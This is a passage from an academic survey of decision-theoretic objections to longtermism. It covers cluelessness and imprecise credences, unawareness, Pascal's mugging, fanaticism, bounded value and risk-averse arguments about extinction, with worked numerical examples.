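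Some philosophers therefore think that we should have imprecise credences, represented by a set of all the probability functions our evidence leaves open. The programme has positive expected value on some of these functions and negative expected value on others, so its expected value has no determinate sign. If its expected value were exactly zero, a side benefit of 1,000 lives would make the programme better than doing nothing. But when the expected value ranges over billions of lives in either direction, the same benefit leaves its sign indeterminate.

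Imprecise credences require a new rule for choosing, and philosophers have proposed several. Suppose we could fund the programme, buy nets that save 1,000 lives, or do nothing. For simplicity, we will ignore any long-run effects of the nets.

| Rule | Programme | Nets | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality: reject an option only if some other is better on every function | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
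| Restrictive: reject an option if some other is better on any function | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Supervaluational: settle only what all the functions agree on | indeterminate | indeterminate | forbidden |
| Maxmin: choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest | forbidden | required | forbidden |

Greaves finds the supervaluational rule the most promising way to explain why these choices feel so uncomfortable. Under maximality, which she calls the liberal criterion, we could simply pick either option, as we would between two equally good ones. Mogensen rejects maxmin as a requirement because it makes us act as if the worst estimate were correct, and rationality doesn't require anyone to be that pessimistic.

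None of these rules requires us to fund the programme. Someone who acts from impersonal concern may still be free to fund it, but Bostrom made the much stronger claim that reducing existential risk should dominate her decisions.

### Ranking ordinary charities

Mogensen applies maximality to a seemingly easy choice between donating to the Make-A-Wish Foundation and donating to the Against Malaria Foundation. Make-A-Wish spends about \$7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. For the same money, the Against Malaria Foundation could buy enough nets to save more than one child's life, and the philosopher Peter Singer argues that saving a life is better than making a wish come true.

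Mogensen agrees that it is better, if all else is equal. But on any reasonable probability function, he thinks, nearly all the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their long-run effects. At about \$4,500 per life, \$7,500 saves 1.7 lives. With $10^{16}$ future lives at stake, the nets lose this advantage if they raise the risk of extinction by

$$\frac{1.7}{10^{16}} = 1.7 \times 10^{-16}$$

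more than the wish does. No study could detect such a difference. If our evidence leaves open even one function on which the nets do this much harm, maximality permits us to choose the wish.

This result is awkward for longtermists because it depends on the same huge numbers that were supposed to give existential risk priority. If only $10^{10}$ future lives were at stake, the nets would have to raise the risk by more than one in ten billion to lose their advantage. It is much harder to believe that a \$7,500 donation would do that.

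Mogensen is inclined to accept the usual ranking, on which granting the wish is worse, but says he knows of no decision theory that supports it while taking both the far future and our uncertainty seriously. He also concedes that he cannot prove a rational person's credences must be spread so widely, but he finds it intuitive that they must and thinks the burden of proof is on those who deny it.

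Another problem with maximality is that it lets you pass up a guaranteed profit. Suppose your credence that it will rain ranges from 10 to 80 per cent. One bet pays \$15 if it stays dry and costs \$10 if it rains, and a second pays \$15 if it rains and costs \$10 if it stays dry. Taking both guarantees a profit of \$5. But each bet has a negative expected value on some of your probability functions, so maximality lets you refuse the first and then the second. Adam Elga used a case like this against imprecise credences, and Mogensen accepts it as a drawback of the rule.

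Maximality can also permit an option that isn't best on any function. If nets do harm by increasing the population, an effective family planning programme would do more good than either nets or granting a wish. A stricter rule that permits only options that are best on at least one function might therefore exclude granting the wish. Mogensen is not sure that suitable alternatives exist, because many programmes that looked sensible have failed or made things worse.

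Another objection, from *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, is that no sharp line separates plausible probability functions from implausible ones, yet what maximality permits can depend on exactly where we draw it. In the example with the nets that save 1,000 lives, suppose that on every function in our set the programme lowers the risk by at least one in a trillion, which is worth 10,000 lives. We would then have to fund the programme. If we add one barely plausible function on which it *raises* the risk by one in a trillion, funding it becomes optional. It is hard to believe that so much depends on one marginal function. But if we give such functions less weight instead of including or excluding them, we come close to using precise credences again.

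### How Greaves and MacAskill reply

Greaves and MacAskill accept that trivial decisions have huge, unpredictable effects, but they think these effects cancel out in expectation. They deny that the effects of spending on existential risk cancel out in the same way. Money for AI safety research might make AI safer, as intended, and they think it is too pessimistic to insist that the money is no more likely to help than to make matters worse.

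This doesn't quite answer the worry, because the harm might be larger than the benefit. If a project has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by $10^{-6}$ and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by $2 \times 10^{-6}$, it is more likely to help than to harm, but it still raises the risk by $0.2 \times 10^{-6}$ on average.

A second complaint is that their probabilities are arbitrary. They have some sympathy with this, but argue that credences can be unreasonable even when nobody has a watertight argument against them. Their example is the pessimistic estimate that \$100 spent on AI safety saves only 0.001 lives. For imprecise credences, they argue less confidently that no reasonable set of probability functions would include even one with an estimate that low. But the spending is still beneficial if it saves 0.001 lives. Critics worry more about functions on which it does harm, and to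 exclude those we need evidence about the direction of the effect as well as its size.

They also consider ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mix of red and black. Similarly, a donor might prefer nets, whose direct benefits we can estimate well, to a speculative attempt to prevent extinction.

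Greaves and MacAskill answer that an altruist should care about ambiguity in how the world goes, not in the difference she makes. Suppose you already stand to win \$100 if a ball from the unknown urn is red. An extra bet that pays \$100 if the same ball is black looks ambiguous by itself, but together the two bets guarantee you \$100. Similarly, preparing for pandemics need not make humanity's prospects more ambiguous, since the risk of extinction is already very unclear. They also think ambiguity aversion is irrational, which some philosophers dispute. Even so, they list cluelessness among the weakest points in the case for strong longtermism.

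### When far-future effects matter little

Perhaps cluelessness is less common than it seems because far-future effects are usually too small, in expectation, to change which option is best. *The scope of longtermism* (Thorstad 2021) argues that this is true of many decisions. It examines how often the best option is a "swamping" one, whose expected long-term benefits exceed the expected short-term effects of any available option. Three features of a decision make it less likely that the best option is a swamping one.

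Thorstad calls the first *rapid diminution*, meaning that the probability of a long-term effect falls faster than its size grows. If an effect ten times larger is a hundred times less likely, each step up in size adds a tenth as much to the expected value as the step before. If it is five times less likely, each step adds twice as much, and the largest possible effects account for most of the expected value. To support rapid diminution, Thorstad cites research on how long historical shocks last. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s, and half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, economists found no significant differences in standard economic measures between the areas hit hardest and the rest. Some effects may have lasted much longer, including the damage that the slave trade did to social trust in parts of Africa, but Thorstad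 thinks such findings are rare and often disputed.

The second feature is *washing out*, in which possible benefits and harms largely cancel in expectation. If we start with no idea whether an act will help or harm the far future, and then get only weak evidence, we should stay close to where we began. One simple statistical model gives

$$\text{revised estimate} = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2} \times \text{raw estimate},$$

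where $s$ measures how widely the true effects of such acts vary around zero, and $e$ how large our errors tend to be. If $e^2$ is 99 times $s^2$, a forecast of 1,000 lives saved shrinks to 10. Thorstad thinks our errors are large. Forecasts over 20 or 30 years have a mixed record, he knows of almost no tests over centuries, and value is harder to predict than a single quantity such as malaria deaths.

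Thorstad suggests that washing out could explain why we are not clueless in everyday life. But this explanation works only if we start by assuming a rough symmetry between good and bad effects. Greaves and Mogensen deny that we are justified in assuming this symmetry when there are specific reasons on both sides, so washing out cannot settle the complex cases on its own.

The third feature is *option unawareness*. If masked men chase you down an alley, you don't act wrongly by failing to burst a steam pipe you never thought of using. Similarly, treating seventeen particular children for blindness on particular days might greatly improve the course of history, but a donor choosing among half a dozen charities cannot pick that option. If one option in a thousand is swamping, and we treat the options as independent, a choice among twelve has only about a 1.2 per cent chance of including any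 swamping options.

Thorstad does not say what proportion of decisions longtermism still applies to. He concludes that it probably fails for the donor who wants to prevent childhood blindness, but may have held when the United States Congress decided in the 1990s to fund the Spaceguard Survey. The survey has tracked about 95 per cent of nearby asteroids over a kilometre wide, at a cost of \$70 million. If humanity avoids extinction, it can survive for a long time, and astronomers can predict asteroid impacts well.

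His figures for the survey contain a slip. Such an asteroid hits the Earth about once in 6,000 centuries, and Thorstad assumes a one in a million chance that an undetected one would cause extinction. With $10^{13}$ future lives, he gets a cost of about \$7 per life. But the inputs give

$$10^{13} \times \frac{1}{6{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1{,}700 \text{ lives},$$

or about \$42,000 each. The \$7 figure leaves out the factor of 6,000. The survey matches the nets only if we expect about $10^{14}$ future lives and assume that a warning would always save us.

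Even if Thorstad is right about most decisions, his argument does little to limit Bostrom's claim. A philanthropist free to support any cause needs only one good swamping option, and the survey might have been one.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

So far we have assumed that we can at least list the relevant outcomes, but a medieval longtermist could not have done so. Greaves and MacAskill imagine that she might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, without ever considering the benefits of science. We too are presumably unaware of things that would change our minds.

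They think ordinary expected value theory can handle this. We can add an outcome called "everything I haven't thought of" and give it a probability and a value. Thinking more might change those numbers, but so might any new information, and we can only act on what we know now. It also doesn't matter if we have overlooked the best options, since their argument needs only one that is good enough.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that this does not work. Under ordinary uncertainty, we know which outcomes we are trading off against each other. Under unawareness, we don't know what is in the extra category, so any value we give it is arbitrary. Suppose the outcomes we can list have a 99 per cent probability and make a project look worth 1,000 lives. If the other 1 per cent has an average value of $U$, the total is

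$$0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times U,$$

which is negative whenever $U$ is below −99,000. In a future with $10^{16}$ lives, that is a very small number.

In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) proposes that we use a range of expected values, covering every plausible way of filling in what we cannot specify. Unless one option is better than another on all of these, we have no justification for ranking them by their total consequences. He thinks we lack this justification for every pair of options, including those aimed at making AI safe, so impartial concern for consequences gives us no guidance. We could still be guided by other values, such as honesty and compassion.

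One argument for setting $U$ to zero is that we have no idea whether the unknown considerations are good or bad. DiGiovanni replies that discovering a new consideration should change what we expect of those still unknown, so the good and bad possibilities no longer balance. This does not seem decisive, since someone who gives a coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads is not shown to have been unreasonable when she changes her mind after seeing it land. He argues more convincingly that the ideas which occur to us are a biased sample, perhaps because we notice the ones we find interesting, and that people trying to do the most good have repeatedly found considerations that reversed their conclusions.

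DiGiovanni argues that unawareness makes us clueless about the far future but not about crossing the road, because we can trust our judgement when we understand how something works and have often succeeded in similar cases. A surgeon meets both conditions, but nobody meets either when predicting how an action will affect civilisations spread across the galaxy. Critics reply that our judgement about the far future might still be slightly better than chance, and that this is enough to favour one option over another. DiGiovanni thinks it could also be worse than chance if our errors are systematic, and that we cannot say how to weigh these possibilities.

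The dispute is unresolved, and the EA Forum held a *Cluelessness Critiques Week* on it in August 2026. It matters for priorities as well as theory. DiGiovanni points out that someone who sets aside the effects she is clueless about should arguably concentrate on helping people in the near term, while someone who insists on a best guess about everything should take account of as many speculative considerations as she can.

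### Whether preventing extinction is an exception

Preventing extinction seems to be the best candidate for an exception to the difficulty of foreseeing long-term effects, because its main effect, humanity's survival, is easy to describe and could last for a very long time. Anyone who has decided that this survival is good can conclude that an asteroid impact that ended it would be bad, without predicting what politics will be like in thousands of years.

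To prevent extinction, we have to fund particular projects, such as a telescope, a laboratory or a campaign, and each of these also affects the risk of extinction indirectly. Let $d$ be the amount by which a project directly reduces the risk, and suppose that its indirect effects could raise or lower the risk by up to $e$. The total reduction is then between $d - e$ and $d + e$, so we can be sure it is positive only if $d$ is greater than $e$. For bed nets, $d$ is zero. For the asteroid survey, $d$ is positive but, on Thorstad's inputs, at most about $1.7 \times 10^{-10}$.

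Suppose the survey makes it one percentage point more likely that somebody will build a deflection system, and that such a system would add one in a million to the risk of extinction through misuse. The indirect harm is then $10^{-8}$, about 60 times the direct benefit. These figures are invented and leave out the benefits of a deflection system, but they show that even the textbook case is not clearly exempt from the problem. Thorstad mentions the danger of deflection technology but does not include it in his calculation.

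Projects aimed at larger risks could have a much larger $d$, so it would take larger side effects to cancel their direct benefits. But we know less about whether these projects work. Astronomers can calculate the orbits of asteroids, whereas the risks from engineered diseases and AI depend on how people respond to our efforts. Mogensen doubts that maximality rationally requires us to try to reduce such risks, because we have so little evidence that these attempts succeed. Measures that are hard to misuse, such as better protective masks, seem safer than research that could also help an attacker.

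Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, denies that we can reasonably expect anything we do now to make the world better over a billion years or more. One of his arguments is that our actions have some chance of producing infinitely many good and bad effects, which would wash out any finite benefit in expectation. Infinity minus infinity has no definite value, so we could learn nothing from the sum. But this applies to saving a drowning child just as much as to preventing extinction, unless we limit how far ahead we look. With a limit of a million years, for example, the infinities disappear, and a project whose direct effect on survival is clearly larger than its side effects could still be as valuable as saving an enormous number of lives.

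## Very small probabilities of very large value

Even if we could foresee a project's effects perfectly, it might change the chance of extinction by only a tiny amount. Bostrom valued cutting that chance by $10^{-8}$ at a hundred million lives, so on his figures the cut is better than saving a million people for certain. But the cut has only one chance in a hundred million of making any difference, so choosing it would almost certainly mean letting a million people die for no benefit. According to a post on the EA Forum, Greaves and MacAskill count objections to this kind of reasoning among the strongest arguments against strong longtermism.

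### Pascal's mugging and the St Petersburg game

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who stops Blaise Pascal but has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks for the wallet anyway and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. When Pascal refuses, the mugger offers 2,000 times as much. Pascal refuses again, because he thinks the man is much less likely to produce 20,000 livres than 100. Finally, the mugger claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal any finite number of extra happy days.

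Pascal's credence that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word is one in ten quadrillion, or $10^{-16}$. The money in his wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger promises a thousand quadrillion days, so the expected gain is

$$10^{18} \times 10^{-16} = 100 \text{ days},$$

a hundred times what the wallet is worth. Pascal believes in maximising the expected number of happy days, so he hands it over.

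Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, admitted that he had no satisfactory solution. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, observes that Bostrom's mugger never answers Pascal's point about the 20,000 livres. If our credence falls at least as fast as the promise grows, a larger promise never makes paying more attractive. That seems right for ordinary promises, but once Pascal has granted that the man might have magical powers, it is hard to say what evidence makes $10^{1000}$ days so much less credible than $10^{18}$. Russell (2022) continues the story in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, where a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected value.

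These replies are about how far to trust the mugger and our own calculations, so they don't help with a game whose odds everyone knows. In the St Petersburg game, you toss a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on the first toss you get 2 units of value, on the second 4, on the third 8, and so on. The expected value is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 4 + \tfrac{1}{8} \times 8 + \dots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \dots,$$

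which is infinite. Half of all players get only 2 units, and one in 512 gets more than 1,000. Yet someone who maximises expected value would give up any finite amount of value to play once.

Fanaticism is the view that for any finite value $v$ and any probability $\varepsilon$ above zero, however small, there is some finite value $V$ such that a probability $\varepsilon$ of getting $V$, and nothing otherwise, is better than getting $v$ for certain. If we rank options by expected value, $V$ only has to be larger than $v/\varepsilon$. A $10^{-20}$ chance of saving more than $10^{29}$ lives is then better than saving a billion for certain, and Bostrom's largest estimate of the number of future lives is far above $10^{29}$.

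In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger meets a descendant of Pascal in a pub and asks for a pint. He no longer needs magic, because he relies on research about humanity's long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it.

### The devil's 50,000 deals

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard it is to avoid fanaticism. In their example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability $0.999^2$, and keeps making offers that each multiply the payoff by 10 and the chance of success by 0.999.

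| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 693 | $10^{693}$ | 0.5 |
| 4,603 | $10^{4{,}603}$ | 0.01 |
| 50,000 | $10^{50{,}000}$ | $2 \times 10^{-22}$ |

Each trade looks excellent because it multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99 and adds only a tiny risk. But after 50,000 trades you will almost certainly die that night, and it seems foolish to have traded away a guaranteed year of life.

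If we say the last ticket is better than the first, we move toward fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. To avoid it, we could say that one of the trades was not an improvement. They call a theory *timid* if it implies that, for some payoff, no increase in its size can make up for a slight fall in its probability. Or we could say that every trade was an improvement but the last ticket is no better than the first, which means giving up transitivity.

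The choice doesn't depend on the numbers in the story. Unless timidity is true, a large enough increase in payoff always outweighs a slight drop in probability. We can therefore start with any certain good and move to a better gamble with a slightly lower probability, then repeat this until the probability is as small as we like. By transitivity, the final gamble is better than the certain good.

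Giving up transitivity could be expensive. If you prefer each ticket to the one before, and also prefer the first to the last, the devil can charge you a small fee for every trade, charge you again to return your original ticket, and then start over. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour giving up transitivity, but they think the problems with the other options make it reasonable to take this one more seriously.

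Timidity is much stranger than the ordinary caution its name suggests. Suppose a machine has a 10 per cent chance of being switched on, in which case it saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers a new model that saves 10,000, but 1 per cent of the time when switched on it malfunctions and saves only 999. A third model saves 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions. After a thousand such changes, the machine has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving $10^{1003}$ people and otherwise saves nobody. Each change seems clearly better, but a timid theory may rank the final machine no higher than the original.

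Fanaticism has a different problem, which does not depend on expected value theory. Beckstead and Thomas prove that anyone who accepts fanaticism can construct a gamble like the St Petersburg game that is better than every one of its possible results. Whatever you won, you would swap it for another go at the same game. This conflicts with the principle that one gamble is better than another if it is better than everything the other could give you, because the game would then have to be better than itself.

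Being unsure which theory is right may not protect us from fanaticism either. Suppose you favour a timid theory but give some credence to a fanatical one, and you take a weighted average of the two theories' utilities. The fanatical theory's utilities have no upper limit, so neither does the average, and your preferences become fanatical however little credence you give that theory. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that you could treat this as an objection to averaging. One alternative is to follow the theory you find most credible.

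### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) describes a donor with \$2,000. She can buy bed nets, which will certainly save one life, or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, in the hope that conscious life could use it to survive forever. The chance that her donation makes the difference might be $10^{-100}$. Wilkinson admits that his intuition is against funding the research, but argues that we should overrule it.

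One reason to doubt our intuitions against fanaticism is that people judge small probabilities poorly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. In another, many people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of catastrophic loss. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, grants that we have such biases but still thinks we should reject fanaticism. It seems possible to misjudge a 1 per cent risk and still be right about a chance of $10^{-100}$.

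Wilkinson also has arguments that do not depend on distrusting intuition. Suppose fanaticism is false because no one-in-a-million chance, whatever the prize, is better than saving a billion people for certain. If a large enough prize could still make such a chance better than saving one person for certain, then our ranking of the risky option and the certain one changes when we multiply all the stakes by a billion. Wilkinson finds this arbitrary, since every life adds the same amount of value.

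Suppose instead that a one-in-a-million chance of a prize, however large, is never better than even the smallest certain good. Then somewhere between one in a million and certainty there must be two almost equal probabilities where no prize at the lower probability is better than the most trivial prize at the higher one. That is harder to believe than that the scale of the stakes matters, particularly for someone who already thinks that value, or the utility we assign to it, has an upper limit.

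Wilkinson's other arguments concern events that we cannot affect. Someone might think that a one-in-a-million chance of saving a vast number of people is no better than saving one person for certain. Suppose she also cares about the total value of the world's history, including that of ancient Egypt, about which she is very uncertain. For any given total, the certain rescue brings history up to it only if history would otherwise fall short by less than one life. The gamble has a one-in-a-million chance of bringing history up to that total even if it would otherwise fall far short.

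Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that history would fall short of the chosen total, but only a three in ten million chance that it would fall short by less than one life. The certain rescue then adds three in ten million to the chance of reaching the total, and the gamble adds five in ten million. With some patterns of uncertainty, the gamble gives a higher chance of reaching *every* total we might choose. Almost everyone accepts stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it gives a higher chance of reaching at least each possible level of value. So the non-fanatic must prefer the gamble, only because she is uncertain about ancient Egypt.

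Her position is stranger still if she can resolve her uncertainty. Wilkinson supposes that she is unsure how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley, and that years of research would tell her exactly. Whatever she found, she would go back to thinking the gamble no better than the certain rescue. She knows this in advance, yet she must prefer the gamble until she has done the research.

Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, is not persuaded by this argument or by a related one from Beckstead and Thomas, because the general principles behind them are also inconsistent with fanaticism. Suppose a fanatic can play either the ordinary St Petersburg game or a separate one in which every prize is one unit smaller. The ordinary game is clearly better. But if she learned what its prize would be, which is always a finite amount, she would prefer to play the other game instead. So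 she too knows that she would change her mind, whatever she learned.

Restricted versions of the principles support fanaticism, but Russell finds all the consistent positions very strange. This seems to make Wilkinson's argument much weaker than it first appears, since both supporters and opponents of fanaticism must sometimes make choices they know they would reverse if they learned more.

We could also deny that small probabilities always require the same treatment. According to a summary on the EA Forum, Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* argues against a general form of anti-fanaticism, on which it is always better to improve every outcome than to shift a little probability to an astronomically better outcome. Tarsney argues that a series of choices made this way can leave someone with a prospect she thinks worse than the one she started with. Perhaps, then, we may take long shots but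 don't have to. That would not be enough for Bostrom, who claims that reducing existential risk ought to dominate.

### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714 Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested that we treat very small probabilities as if they were zero. Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith have defended versions of this idea more recently. Smith argues that people with limited time cannot make their probabilities perfectly precise, so if we may ignore impossible outcomes, we must also be allowed to ignore nearly impossible ones. Wilkinson replies that the new limit would then need a margin of error too. If we may ignore everything below one in a million, we may also ignore everything below two in a million, then three, and eventually everything. (Smith's preferred version sets the limit below the least likely outcome whenever there are finitely many, so it doesn't actually rule out fanaticism.)

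Monton argues that you only live once. Maximising expected value works well over a long enough series of gambles, but nobody lives long enough for a chance of one in a quadrillion to average out. Wilkinson thinks this may be right when only your own life is at stake. But how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and their gambles can average out even if yours do not.

It is surprisingly hard to say what we are supposed to ignore. An even chance of ten more happy years is not a small probability, but we can divide those years into a vast number of slightly different possible lives, each extremely unlikely. If we ignore every one of them, the even chance of ten more years is worth nothing.

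Beckstead and Thomas suggest a repair in which we list the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignore the extremes at both ends, except to break ties. With a limit of one in 100,000, we would ignore the worst and the best 0.001 per cent of the possibilities. But the rule gives strange results near the limit, wherever we put it. Under the rule, a chance of saving $10^{80}$ people just below the limit is no better than a slightly higher chance of saving one person. We should also still take some extreme long shots, since a probability of 1.1 in 100,000 is above the limit and a large enough prize at that probability would outweigh any certain good.

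Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* lists knowledge-based discounting among the other options. This means ignoring possibilities that we know will not occur, whatever probabilities we would have assigned them. It may explain our reaction to the mugger better, because Pascal arguably knows that the man has no magical powers, whereas someone with a lottery ticket doesn't know that it will lose. But the devil's last ticket is a kind of lottery ticket, so it is unclear whether this rule would let us refuse it.

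### A limit on value

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to say that value has an upper limit. Suppose that saving $N$ lives has the value

$$\frac{N}{1 + N/10^{12}}.$$

A rescue of ordinary size counts almost in full, but no rescue is ever worth more than $10^{12}$ lives. A future of $10^{16}$ lives comes very close to that limit, and a future of $10^{52}$ adds practically nothing more. Bostrom's cut of $10^{-8}$ is then worth about 10,000 lives instead of a hundred million, and saving a million people for certain is much better. If we put the limit at $10^{15}$, the same cut is worth about nine million lives and beats the million. The result depends on where the limit is, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could tell us. (If most flourishing futures come close to the limit, they will also be about equally good, which would help maxipok.)

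A limit on the total value of the world makes the importance of our actions depend on things that have nothing to do with them. If distant galaxies already contain enough happy lives, the total is near the limit and nothing we do can increase it much. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would be trivial because things went well in remote galaxies long ago.

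A limit on value can also favor options with only a tiny chance of doing any good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was wonderful too, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. The utopians can either give everyone alive a modest benefit, or give a few people a similar benefit only if the conspiracy theory is true. If the past was wonderful, the world is so close to the limit that benefiting everyone adds almost nothing. The second option may therefore be better, even though it almost certainly won't help anyone.

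We must also decide whether there is a limit to how bad suffering can be in total. If there is, then once enough people have been tortured, torturing another million makes the world hardly any worse, which is very hard to accept. If only the value of happiness is limited, tiny chances of vast suffering can outweigh all the good we could achieve.

### Risk aversion and hastening extinction

A cautious person might think it better to save ten people for certain than to have an even chance of saving nine or eleven. Standard expected utility theory represents this caution by having each additional life saved add less utility than the one before. Such caution prevents fanaticism only if total utility has an upper limit, and then it is extreme even in ordinary gambles. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin toss that gives you ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. You could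 increase the happy years to $10^{80}$ by accepting one more second of misery on tails, but you should refuse if ten billion years already take you close enough to the limit.

Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility handles caution by changing the weights we give to probabilities. To evaluate a gamble, we start with its worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. With a cautious function such as $r(p) = p^2$, a $10^{-8}$ chance of saving $10^{16}$ lives is worth

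$$(10^{-8})^2 \times 10^{16} = 1 \text{ life}.$$

This sharply reduces the appeal of long shots but doesn't rule out fanaticism, because the same chance of saving $10^{52}$ lives is worth $10^{36}$.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, argues that risk-averse people, who give extra weight to the worst outcomes, may do better to bring about extinction than to prevent it. His premises are that we should judge actions by their consequences, that the value of the far future is what matters, and that efforts to secure a long happy future also raise the chance of a long miserable one, though by less.

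To see how this can happen, suppose that extinction is worth 0, and that survival has a 70 per cent chance of leading to a happy future worth 100 and a 30 per cent chance of leading to a miserable one worth −100. The expected value of survival is 40. With $r(p) = p^2$, however, its risk-weighted value is

$$-100 + 0.7^2 \times 200 = -2,$$

so extinction comes out slightly better. If the chance of misery is only 20 per cent, survival is worth 28 on the same weighting. The conclusion therefore depends on how likely and how bad a miserable future is, as well as on how averse to risk we should be.

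Pettigrew argues in the published version of *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?* that morality *requires* a risk-averse rule. He bases this on the attitudes to risk of everyone affected, giving more weight to those of more cautious people. In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) doubt that we need to consider other people's attitudes to risk at all. They add that the non-identity problem weakens the case for considering future people's attitudes, since our actions affect who those people will be. They also hold that we should not hasten extinction even if morality calls for considerable risk aversion.

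Pettigrew's result creates a difficulty for anyone who hopes to answer Bostrom simply by being more cautious. Many people regard preventing extinction as the cautious policy, but a rule that focuses on the worst outcomes treats survival as a risk if it could lead to something worse than extinction. One might respond by rejecting risk aversion, or by rejecting the assumption that only consequences matter, since hastening extinction could mean killing everyone alive.

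### Infinite value

If value could be infinite, expected value may fail to rank our options. An action with a 90 per cent chance of infinite good has the same expected value as one with a one-in-a-trillion chance. If there is also some chance of infinite harm, the expected value is undefined.

This can happen even when every prize is finite. In the Pasadena game, a variant of the St Petersburg game, the prizes alternate between gains and losses in such a way that the expected value is

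$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots$$

The terms add up to about 0.69 in this order, but reordering them can make the sum any number, and nothing about the game determines which order is correct.

We could instead rank actions by their chance of producing infinite good, but then finite goods would matter only as tie-breakers. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. They can use their resources either to build a superb but finite utopia or to keep looking for infinite value. If they rank actions by the chance of infinite good, they may keep looking for ever.

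For now, taking infinite value into account might change our reasons more than our choices. We would still want humanity to survive, because a flourishing civilisation is presumably best placed to discover whether infinite value is possible. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that the main reason not to smoke would then be that you might live until somebody found a way to give you infinite value, and the awfulness of lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

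Eric Schwitzgebel draws a more relaxed conclusion from their paradox. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), he argues that we can sometimes set decision theory aside without being irrational, as people have done for most of history. But Bostrom relies on the theory for the cases in which Schwitzgebel thinks it breaks. If Schwitzgebel is right, we can't use it to compare a minute cut in risk with saving a million lives for certain, and we have nothing precise to replace it with.

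### Whether existential risk is a long shot

Many estimates put this century's existential risk at 10 per cent or more, and nobody thinks we should ignore a danger of that size. In this respect, humanity's situation looks unlike Pascal's. But one person's contribution changes the risk only very slightly. On Shulman and Thornley's low estimate, a \$4,000 share of their \$400 billion programme would reduce the risk of global catastrophe by about $10^{-11}$.

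The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* says that the case for such causes is not fundamentally different from the case for voting. One vote almost never decides an election, yet most people don't regard voting as giving in to a mugger. Whether this comparison is compatible with a theory that rejects fanaticism depends on what we apply the theory to. We could apply it to the difference one donor makes, which is a tiny chance of saving the future, or to humanity's prospects as a whole, where the donor raises an already substantial chance of survival by a tiny amount.

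Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80 per cent, and a donor can raise it by $10^{-8}$. If catastrophe would cost $10^{16}$ lives, the donation is worth:

| Rule | Judging the donor's difference | Judging humanity's whole prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 100 million lives | 100 million lives |
| Ignore the extreme 1 in 100,000 at each end | 0 | about 100 million lives |
| Risk-weighted, with $r(p) = p^2$ | 1 life | about 160 million lives |

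Survival and catastrophe have chances of 80 and 20 per cent, so neither is an extreme possibility and the second rule considers both. The third rule gives the donation *more* than its expected value, because it gives extra weight to avoiding a bad outcome that is fairly likely. A limit on value doesn't create this kind of contrast between donor and society, because it reduces the stakes without changing the probabilities.

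Stochastic dominance gives a different dividing line and doesn't require us to take every long shot. Wilkinson reports an argument by Tarsney that, given our uncertainty about the rest of the universe, it favours many gambles with at least a one-in-a-billion chance of success, and probably some with much lower chances. A government that can cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is far above that line, while the \$4,000 donor, at $10^{-11}$, may be below it.

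Ignoring each donor's difference is hard to defend. A million donors who can each reduce the risk by $10^{-8}$ could together reduce it by one percentage point. If each ignores her own contribution, nobody gives, although they may all agree that the joint result is well worth the cost. The same can happen to one person over time. If each car journey without a seat belt adds one in ten million to your chance of being killed, you might ignore the risk every time, but over 30,000 journeys it adds up to about 0.3 per cent.

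This defence works only when the small chances add up. A million people who each pay the mugger do not make it much more likely that one of them will be rewarded, because all their chances depend on whether he has magical powers. Similarly, a research programme that can succeed only if a theory with a one-in-a-billion probability is true has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of success, even with a million donors. Wilkinson's remark that fanatical choices turn out well if people repeat them often enough is true only of gambles that are sufficiently independent.

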